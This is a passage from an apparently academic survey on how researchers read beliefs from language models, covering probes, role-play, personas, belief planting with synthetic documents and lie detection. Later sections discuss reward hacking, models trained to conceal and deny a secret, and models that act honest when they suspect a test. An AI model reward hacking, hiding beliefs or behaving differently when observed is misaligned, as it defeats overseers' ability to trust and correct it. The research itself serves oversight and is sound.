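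This is better evidence than an ordinary self-report because the researcher knows the correct answer. However, adding a direction for "bread" may just make the model more likely to write "bread", and a question about unusual thoughts gives it an opportunity to do so. The model should therefore also report nothing unusual when no direction has been added. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about reports of single concepts, not about reports of propositions or the model's attitudes to them.

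Later work has used the same approach to test describers. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts, adapted from Lindsey's list, at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their basic describer was trained on layer 24, but it mentioned the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18. A describer can therefore miss a state in the network by reading the wrong layer.

Self-reports can also miss information that a system uses. Agolli (2026) points out in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that a system may not have access to what shapes its conclusions when it assesses itself. For example, a coding agent might return to a broken file because of a state that represents a failed test. If the process that answers questions about the agent's reasons has no access to that state, the agent could wrongly deny that the test influenced it without lying.

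### When a question creates its answer

A more basic difficulty with asking a language model about a choice is that there may have been no choice to check its answer against. In a well-known psychology experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other one. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers could tell because they had a record of the original choice.

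Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a game. A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user asks for the number several turns later, the model answers "7". The user would naturally assume that the model chose 7 at the start.

Suppose someone plays the game many times and always takes the model's most probable token until the model has to reveal the number. Every game has the same text and the same activations up to that point. If the program then samples the number from the model's probabilities, one game may end with 7 and another with 3. The difference can't come from a secret choice made earlier, because the earlier states were identical. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of assuming such a choice "deferred commitment". Always taking the most probable answer wouldn't remove the problem,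 because the question itself changes the activations that produce the answer.

Shkolnikov applies this to a study by Luo and colleagues, in which a model had to keep a secret concept in mind during a guessing game. At different turns, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in that copy what it had chosen. The answers drifted as the game went on, which Luo and colleagues took to mean that the model's belief about its secret was changing. Shkolnikov suggests that the model may have had no settled secret at any turn. It could have produced a new answer each time it was asked, based on a conversation that had grown longer since the previous question.

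The objection is convincing for arbitrary choices, but it doesn't show that earlier states contain no information about the answer. If the model answers "7" in 95 games out of 100, its state at "DONE" may already favour 7, and an interpretationist might regard a stable enough preference as a choice. The objection is also weaker for facts given in the text. If a text mentions that a file is missing, the model's activations can encode this long before anyone asks, and researchers have decoded facts of that kind from activations in binding experiments.

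A model that answers consistently during the game may not have chosen a number at the start. Once it has answered that its number is above five, that answer is part of the text, and the model can stay consistent by picking a number that fits. A better test would look for a representation of the number in the activations at "DONE", before any question is asked. If changing that representation also changed the number the model later gave, the evidence that it had already chosen would be much stronger.

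The same problem arises when researchers ask a model whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question gives the model a chance to combine clues it hadn't combined before. It might then sincerely report a suspicion that played no part in its earlier behaviour. They prefer to describe activations saved before anyone asked, partly because a describer given one activation has less information to draw new conclusions from.

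Asking a describer about a saved activation can lead it to report a belief that the observed model doesn't hold, even though the question can't create that belief in the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one question-answering describer why a model had given a certain reply about electronic locks, the describer made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A describer that receives no question can't be misled by one, but an overseer then has to wait for it to mention the proposition that matters.

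## Whose belief it is, and how exactly it can be stated

Suppose an activation describer outputs "the pitcher contains oat milk" while a model reads a story. The network may represent that proposition and use it, but the belief could be a character's rather than the model's. An overseer therefore has to know whose belief it is as well as what it is. The overseer also has to know how precisely the belief can be stated, because there may be no fact about whether a system believes one proposition or a slightly different one.

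### A character's belief and the facts of the story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether Mistral-7B distinguishes what is true in a story from what a character believes. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each version with a statement about which milk the pitcher contains. They saved the output of every attention head at the last token, then trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true in the story and others to detect whether Noor believed it.

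Many heads encoded what was true in the story. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Noor believes a true statement if she saw the swap and a false one if she didn't, so a linear probe can't succeed by adding a signal for "true" to a signal for "saw the swap". The heads must already combine the two nonlinearly. A random layer can also produce such combinations, though, so the steering results are better evidence that the model uses this one.

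Without steering, Mistral was right about 95% of the characters who saw what happened and only 33% of those who didn't. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the heads' outputs along the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false". Accuracy on the mistaken characters rose to 66%, and accuracy on the others fell to 85%. Some of the gain may come from the model becoming more likely to treat any character as mistaken. But that wouldn't explain why the share of stories for which it got both versions right also rose, from 31% to 58%. Steering along random directions had almost no effect.

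*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar directions in models that also process images and video. But readings of other people's beliefs seem more fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bortoletto and colleagues found that representations of the all-knowing reader's view were fairly stable, while representations of a character's beliefs shifted with changes to the prompt that shouldn't have mattered.

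Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing view as the model's own belief. This overstates the result, because a model can track what is true in a story without believing it, as with Frodo. The experiment separates a character's belief from the facts of the story, but it doesn't show what the model takes to be true of the real world. That is harder to determine when the model is itself one of the characters.

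### When the conversation changes the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a truth probe on Gemma-3-27B and followed its readings through several conversations. They added "Yes" or "No" to a question and read the activation at that word. To summarise the results, they calculated a margin,

Σ [*φ*(question, right answer) − *φ*(question, wrong answer)],

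where *φ* is the probe's score. A positive margin means that the right answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the wrong answers do.

In a warm-up experiment, the user declared it "opposite day" and asked for false answers. After two examples, the margin for basic science questions became negative. The probe may have learned to detect which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that its direction had to track the facts in both.

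The new probe still failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one in which a model came to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it praised the power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's answers changed in much the same way:

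| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% right | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains this better than the idea that the conversation changed the model's mind. When they used a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched whenever the speaker did. Someone who had been persuaded wouldn't change sides at every turn. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, which suggests that taking part in a conversation matters more than the ideas in it.

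Either way, a probe that works at the start of a conversation can give reversed readings later on. Retraining the probe on one kind of distortion didn't protect it against another. The problem may be worse in larger models, since the readings changed less in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly at all in the 4-billion one. Steering was also unreliable, because the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the conversation.

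### Playing Darwin

Other kinds of role-play barely change truth-probe scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. With only a prompt describing the character, the model gave the character's name, birthplace and era as its own every time. But the statements that the character would have accepted scored only somewhat higher on the truth probe than other falsehoods on the same topics, and still didn't reach the range of true statements.

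The team also trained models to take on a character and compared them with models showing *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour (here, bad medical advice) makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They presented a false claim as the model's own and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and tested whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question.

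| Training | Change in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, which also trains on the character's values and self-descriptions | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, so it isn't strictly comparable. The change of 0.28, for example, is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities. But the first two rows concern the same characters, and there deeper training has a larger effect on both the probe scores and the behaviour. The two measures are also related to some extent for individual statements. After the lighter training, the model defended about 7% of claims with a fairly low probe score and 27% of those with a fairly high one. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character.

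These results seem hard to reconcile with the reversals in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of a statement by the user, where the model may not be in character, but placing the statements in the model's own turn made little difference. The two experiments also used different models and forms of question. Perhaps the subject matters most, since a model has plenty of independent information about the aether and much less about whether it is conscious, but that wouldn't explain the results for chakras. Nobody has run both experiments on the same model.

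### Gemini as Qwen

A prompt can also give a model a false belief about itself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares two kinds of prompt that look alike to someone labelling lies. One kind comes from MASK, an honesty test that pressures models to lie. In one example, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and then assured the President that everything was safe.

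Stage directions like these suggest that Gemini was writing fiction. To check, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real developers. Asking about this might have led the models to doubt the prompts, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt most probably had. It guessed "AI safety researcher" and "AI engineer" very often for MASK but rarely for the control set.

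In the other kind of prompt, the system instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. All four models tested rated such prompts far more plausible than MASK's. Smith and colleagues followed both kinds with "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again after a MASK prompt, but usually still said it was Qwen after the Qwen prompt. It changed that answer only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or when given contrived prompts resembling jailbreaks.

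Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain Qwen prompt probably changes what Gemini believes about itself, rather than simply getting it to obey its system instructions. When those instructions told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the role on request, as it did with obviously fictional characters. The researchers also could not easily persuade Gemini that it was Qwen during a conversation with no system instructions.

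That would be a reasonable change of belief, because a model can't look up who made it and developers often tell a model its name in the system instructions. But the only evidence is what Gemini said. "Pretend" also implies that the role may end, so a very obedient model could behave the same way without believing anything new. Running a truth probe on "Google trained me" under both the plain prompt and the "pretend" prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. If the prompt did change the belief, "I am Qwen" is a mistake, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would train a lie detector on a wrong label.

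### Who or what does the believing

The argument between two copies of a model is puzzling only if we assume that one believer holds both views. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for the believer. The most obvious is the model itself, meaning its weights and architecture, but the same weights produce a Darwin persona in one conversation and a coding assistant in another, so no coherent set of beliefs fits everything they do. Hardware is no better a candidate, since one chip may process many conversations at once and a single conversation may move between data centres.

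Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider the *virtual instance*, which is one model's part in one conversation, wherever it runs. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues even if the provider switches models partway through. Jonathan Birch rejects both. He argues that little more than the transcript links one step of the computation to the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

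Attention links steps more strongly than Birch allows, because each step also retrieves information from vectors stored at earlier ones. In Llama-3-70B, predicting the next word after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 such connections, each carrying 128 numbers. The stored vectors can include information about a planned rhyme that isn't yet in the transcript. A different model that took over would have to compute its own vectors from the transcript and might arrive at another rhyme. This is why Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over the thread.

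Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates based on *personas*, which are stable characters with their own values and apparent beliefs, such as the helpful assistant. In a study they discuss, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles and found that the activations differed mainly in how assistant-like the role was. Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists, using a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had drifted into describing itself as a conscious being. They edited only the stored vectors from the model's own earlier turns, moving them towards the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it.

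If personas have beliefs, the believer could be a persona within one conversation or the same persona wherever it appears. Each candidate changes what a belief reading has to show:

| Believer | What a reading has to show |
|---|---|
| Model | The state appears in conversations of many kinds, whatever role the model is playing |
| Virtual instance | The state lasts through this conversation; other conversations need their own readings |
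| Thread | The state also survives a switch of models, which requires a new probe for the second model |
| Persona in one conversation | The persona was active when the state appeared and is still active |
| Persona across conversations | The state appears whenever the persona is active |

An overseer would like the last row to be right, because tests of the assistant before release would then be evidence about the same believer after release. But the evidence for distinct, stable personas comes mostly from small studies of open models, and some conversations move a model out of the assistant persona even when no one asks it to change.

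*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) takes a more sceptical view. It treats the model as a simulator that can generate many characters, and advises caution about attributing beliefs to simple chatbots because they can't check their claims against the world. It considers such attributions more legitimate for systems that can. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) is more generous. It defends "realism about characters", the view that the character a user talks to has a mind, which emerges as the user and the model try to predict each other. If so, the model's activations contain only part of what makes a belief belong to that character.

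Even an overseer with no interest in this debate has to avoid confusing the model's beliefs with those it attributes to the user. In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin pushed Qwen towards the assistant persona while it wrote its own turns, and found that its activations along the same direction hardly changed during the user's turns. They suggest that the model uses this direction to represent the user while it reads the user's words. A reading from a probe for "thinks it is conscious" could therefore apply to the model in one sentence and to the user in the next.

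### The lost keycard

Even if the overseer knows who the believer is, there may be no exact way to state what they believe. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office, notices that their keycard is missing and says they left it at home. They may never have considered whether it is on the bed, in the bedroom, on some flat surface or in a coat pocket. Many propositions would describe their belief about equally well, and there may be no deeper fact about which one they believe.

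Asking the person doesn't necessarily help because, as in the game with the secret number, they may form an answer only when asked. Degrees of belief don't solve the problem either, because a person needn't have had an exact credence in "on the bed" before someone asked.

Interpretationists such as Smith and colleagues would expect this. If "at home" and "at home, probably in the bedroom" lead to the same predictions in every situation that matters, nothing makes one attribution correct and the other mistaken.

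It is harder to tell what a model believes when we don't know what it wants. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from what it does because we can guess that it wants food, safety and mates. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Suppose a coding agent runs a slow check whenever *pL* > *c*, where *p* is its credence that there is a bug, *L* is how bad it considers a bug to be, and *c* is how bad the delay is on the same scale. An agent with *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 100 will run the same checks as one with *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 20, because *pL* is 10 for both. We therefore can't tell from the checks alone how likely an agent thinks a bug is.

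More evidence can distinguish these two agents. A researcher could offer each agent a choice between a reward if there is a bug and the same reward if a fair coin lands heads. The first agent should choose the coin and the second should be indifferent, provided that each wants the reward equally whether or not there is a bug. In the keycard case, however, even complete evidence might be consistent with several descriptions.

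### Can a thought log have one right answer?

In *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, Marcus Ashby uses this kind of indeterminacy to argue against Chalmers's thought log. He starts from a worry, found in W. V. O. Quine and Davidson, that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit a system equally well. For an interpretationist, the log then has no single correct sequence of beliefs and desires to record. Its contents will depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices, which makes it a useful heuristic rather than a record of facts about the system. Ashby sees two ways to avoid this conclusion, either rejecting interpretationism or justifying constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

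Representationalists take the first way, holding that the network's structure can settle questions that behaviour leaves open. If a state links the keycard to "home" and doesn't involve "bed", they would say the system believes that the card is at home. The binding experiments show that researchers can sometimes find such links. Structure could also distinguish the two coding agents if one part of the network encoded the probability of a bug and another encoded how bad the bug would be.

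But this reply works only to the extent that the representations are precise. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature also responded to other bridges, and there may be no exact answer to which bridges it represents. Some beliefs may have no separate representation. The person without a keycard surely believes that the card isn't on the moon, although they have probably never thought about it. Smith and colleagues accept that an explicit representation might be enough for belief, but deny that it is necessary. Their analogy is a chess program that regularly plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding such attacks, although it has no feature that represents them.

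An overseer can also accept a weaker conclusion than Ashby's, and log only what all the equally good interpretations have in common. For the keycard, that would be "at home", which is true and enough for a colleague to know where to look. This approach fails when the interpretations have nothing useful in common. For example, on one interpretation an agent skipped a test because it believed the code worked, and on another because it believed nobody would check. The log would then record only that the agent skipped the test. But these two interpretations predict different behaviour, for instance when the agent learns that someone will check, so the dispute is about missing evidence, which researchers can look for.

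### Acceptance and fragmented belief

A system's attitude toward a claim can be as uncertain as the claim's content. Friedman and Duede argue that truth probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. For example, a lawyer may accept during a trial that a client is innocent without believing it.

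A standard probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance because its training labels only mark statements as true or false, and a system could believe a true statement or merely accept it. Someone would have to build a dataset with examples of both, which Friedman and Duede consider a research problem in itself. Varying the stakes, as in the test for the coding agent, wouldn't be enough without an independent reason to label each case as belief or acceptance, because the probe might learn only to detect high stakes.

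Beliefs are even harder to identify if they are fragmented, meaning that a person can have a belief in one context and lack it in another. Friedman and Duede take this view from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. Many people can't think of an English word ending in "mt", but they immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. They can use the information to recognize the word but not to come up with it. If models are similar, a probe trained on true-or-false statements might correctly find a belief that the model uses to judge such statements but can't use when it writes code. The probe's result would then be misleading about the coding task.

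Fragmentation could also explain the conversations in which Gemma's readings reversed. The model might have one set of beliefs about consciousness in ordinary question answering and another in long discussions about itself. If the second set is role-play, it should disappear once the role ends. If it is acceptance, it should depend on the stakes of being wrong. If the model really changed its mind, the second set should persist into unrelated tasks until new evidence arrives. A single reading is compatible with all of these explanations, so researchers would need several, varying the role, the stakes and the evidence separately.

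### What better tools could settle

Several of these mistakes are ordinary measurement errors. Better tools could identify whether a state represents a belief of the model, the user or a character. An overseer who monitored the active persona along with the truth direction could notice when a reading is out of date, and probes trained on long conversations might reverse less often. With suitable experiments, researchers could also distinguish role-play from acceptance, and both from a belief the model has only in some contexts.

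Better tools won't necessarily show which candidate is the believer. Two researchers could agree on every activation in the argument about consciousness and still disagree about whether it involved one believer that switched roles or two that took turns. More precise measurements also won't show whether the believer thinks the card is on the bed if its thoughts and behaviour never settled the question. An overseer can often work around both problems by claiming less. For example, the claim "While acting as the assistant in this conversation, the system treats the login test as failed" doesn't specify what the believer is or exactly how the system represents the failure, but it is still specific enough that it could turn out to be false.

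## Checking belief readings against behaviour and planted beliefs

Nobody can look up what a language model believes, so researchers have to check belief readings indirectly. They can compare a reading with what the model says and does in other situations, or train a model to hold a belief they have chosen and see whether the reading matches it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Someone who thinks rain is likely will take an umbrella, move the picnic indoors and turn down a bet on sunshine. If beliefs explain behaviour, a single degree of belief should predict all three choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether this holds for language models.

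They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each case had one unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether the patient had the disease. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, in separate prompts. Three asked how probable the fact was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

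Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to act if the probability was above a third. The second said that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. The third offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. For a model with degree of belief *z*, the bet is worth 2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *z* is above a third. A model that chooses only by the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three.

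Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden number *z*, and that the probability *P* of a "yes" to a given decision follows

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β log[*z*/(1 − *z*)],

with β greater than zero. They fitted α and β for each question on some of the cases. For a new case, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. The restriction on β matters because a single number can encode any behaviour at all if the decoding is flexible enough. Here a higher *z* always has to make the action more likely, as a stronger belief should.

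Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for probes. Here it is the chance that a case where the model said "yes" gets a higher predicted probability than one where it said "no". The most capable models reached AUCs above 0.90, and weaker models did much worse. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a framing and a subject left out of the fitting. Asking these models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined.

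A high AUC shows that *z* predicts the model's answers, but the model could still be wrong about which patients are ill. The network may also contain nothing corresponding to *z*, since a short formula that added up risk factors and applied a different cut-off for each question could score just as well. An interpretationist can still count the result as evidence of belief, whereas a representationalist would want evidence from inside the network. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

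Wilder adds in a blog post that being predictable isn't enough for having beliefs. Any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and preferences if they are bizarre enough, so explaining behaviour by beliefs means assuming a roughly rational agent that believes what it should, given its information.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A correct belief reading from one run may therefore fail to match the model's behaviour in another, so anyone checking a probe against behaviour should compare the two within the same run.

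### Probabilities that don't add up

A model's stated probabilities can predict its choices and still break the rules of probability. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that models assigned lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. This is roughly like being more confident that a town is in Bavaria than that it is in Germany. Some of the models' confidence scores looked well calibrated, and common calibration methods left these violations unchanged.

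The two results are compatible, because Smolin and Wilder's main measure depends on how well *z* ranks cases. A model could rank patients sensibly by risk while giving inconsistent numbers for related questions. An overseer who only needs to know which of two risks a model rates higher could use such a reading, but shouldn't treat a reading of 0.7 as a true credence.

Beliefs should also stay consistent as a conversation gets longer, unless new evidence arrives. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on which any answer counted as correct, so that a model couldn't look inconsistent just because it was bad at the task. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, although models with that training also made more logical errors.

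Models can also misreport the systematic reasons for their choices. When a model chooses between two options, the attribute it names as decisive is only sometimes the one that best predicts its choices. Some researchers call this "superficial belief". Behaviour over many choices is therefore a better check on a belief reading than the model's explanation of a single choice.

### When actions don't follow the probe

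Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probe readings directly with actions in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The open model gpt-oss-20b had to move through a small grid, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated how much the model valued each situation by working backwards from its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

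They used the probe readings to calculate the belief-action gap, which is how much value the agent lost on average by not taking the best move according to those readings. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the key is one step to the right and a 20% chance that it is one step to the left, and that reaching it is worth 1. Moving right is then worth 0.8 on average and moving left 0.2, so if the agent moves left, the gap is 0.6.

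Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The gap was slightly larger (0.514 and 0.288) on the moves where every probe was correct, so wrong probe readings don't explain it. Okcu and colleagues describe three examples in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into it. They conclude that some failures come from how a model turns information into action, not from missing information.

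The size of the gap is less certain. In situations not used to fit them, the estimated values predicted which of four moves the model would make 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after. If those values are wrong, a sensible move can look inconsistent. The probes' readings also became vaguer after reasoning, identifying the exact position in 13% of held-out cases, down from 35%. A vaguer belief makes the four moves look more alike in value, which tends to shrink the gap even if the model behaves no more consistently.

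Alternatively, the probes may have read information that the network wasn't using for its moves. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. Editing the activations the probes could read had much less effect.

### The case for starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede expect mismatches like these when researchers look inside a system before they understand what it does. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields, and change them when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched fish hunting that such broad signals are mostly communication, while prey produce narrow ones. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

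For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. They would vary the model's training and instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and the earlier conversation. They would look inside the network only after forming hypotheses from the results. A probe trained on isolated sentences resembles the broad electrical signals in that it may detect a real response that has little to do with how the model behaves during a task.

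The main difficulty with this approach is deception. A model that hides a goal has a reason to act like an honest one whenever it might be under test. If it succeeds, no amount of data from those tests will distinguish the two. An interpretationist can correctly reply that they still differ in what they would do unobserved, but an overseer needs to know about that difference before the model has a chance to act on it. Friedman and Duede mention that models may change their behaviour when they detect observation, but leave open how to design tests that account for this.

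Researchers could combine the two approaches by checking a probe where behaviour is informative, then using it where behaviour might mislead. But this works only if the probe stays accurate when the model is concealing a belief. To test that, researchers need models whose hidden beliefs they already know.

### Planting a belief

One way to get such a model is to plant the belief. The usual method is to train a model on synthetic documents, which another language model writes as if the chosen claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this as follows:

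1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world where the claim is true, including supporting details and consequences. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.
2. A language model suggested types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for each type. It wrote the documents in full and revised them.
3. They put a tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
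4. They trained a chat model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, to predict the text, as in pretraining. They used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared the method with a persuasive system prompt and a direct edit to the weights.

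To test whether the model would apply a claim, they gave it tasks that involved the claim indirectly. For the claim about cakes, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models with the documents or the prompt mostly used the false temperature, but the edited models usually didn't.

The researchers then challenged the claims. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting a reasoning model think for longer made almost no difference.

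Planted beliefs in obvious falsehoods were less stable. The model given a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This looks like the fragmented belief that Friedman and Duede describe. Whether a probe's reading for that law counts as correct may depend on which task the overseer has in mind.

### What the probes found

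Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes on general knowledge and applied them to the planted claims. After document training, the probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false, except when the planted claim was among the most obvious falsehoods. This is encouraging for truth probes because their readings changed along with the belief.

But the persuasive prompt affected the probes in much the same way, even though prompted models often abandoned the claim under pressure. An ordinary truth probe can therefore give the same reading for a claim a model will defend and one it will drop as soon as someone objects.

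In a stricter test, the team looked for any direction that would separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 unplanted claims to the set. They then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 claims and used it to classify the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

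A model may believe a planted claim even if a probe can detect that the claim was planted. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this difference. The probe may therefore have detected how the model learned the claim rather than whether the model believes it.

### Side effects of planting

A planted belief is a useful test case only if the training leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that it often doesn't. They trained chat models on documents that mentioned invented companies and people, then asked whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of "real". The models came to accept the invented things in the documents, but they also became more likely to call other fictional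 things real. Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* is real rose from 3% to 53%, and its probability for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

A researcher who checked only the planted company could mistake this general credulity for a specific belief. Nutter and colleagues call the effect reality drift. They reduced it by training the model on the documents before it had learned to chat, then adding the resulting change in the weights to the finished chat model. This gave 18% for the Tyrell Corporation and 25% for Harry Potter, and the planted belief was about as strong as before. Adding a tag to each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, also removed most of the drift, but it weakened the models' display of the behaviour described in the documents.

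Planted beliefs can also fail to influence what a model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in other ways, but telling the model in its training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable prevents the other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny planted the same idea with about 56,000 documents. The resulting model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under adversarial questioning, and so passed tests like those of Slocum and colleagues.

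When Jose and Stastny trained this model to reward hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Across four runs, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of bad behaviour, while the model without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, and models that later learned to reward hack did make more such judgments. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, so a model can seem to hold a belief that doesn't shape its later learning as expected.

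This doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief. The training prompts may have worked by giving permission in that particular situation. If so, even a sincere belief that reward hacking is acceptable might not have protected the model. The experiments also covered only one model and one training environment. Later training is still a useful extra check because it doesn't depend on asking the model about the belief.

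### Models that keep a secret

To test lie detection, researchers need a model that has a belief and denies it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model on advice that always suited a female user, and on examples of it denying that it knew the user's gender. They then tested it on questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. It did about as well as a copy without this training that had been told the gender in the prompt.

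Another model, acting as an auditor, had to guess the secret. Tools that read activations helped it, but the best methods used only text. In one of these, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves ("My secret is:") and let the model finish it. Behaviour can reveal what a model denies, at least if someone can put the model in a situation its training in secrecy didn't cover.

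In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models trained to deceive or conceal something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They tested several versions of the gender model on new tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The version from Cywiński and colleagues that should have believed the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

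Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own, all of which write out their reasoning. They verified the hidden beliefs mainly from that reasoning, and discarded any response in which it showed no clear sign of the belief. On the new tasks, their gender models assumed the intended gender 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with another. A perfect model wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks allow an answer that doesn't depend on gender.

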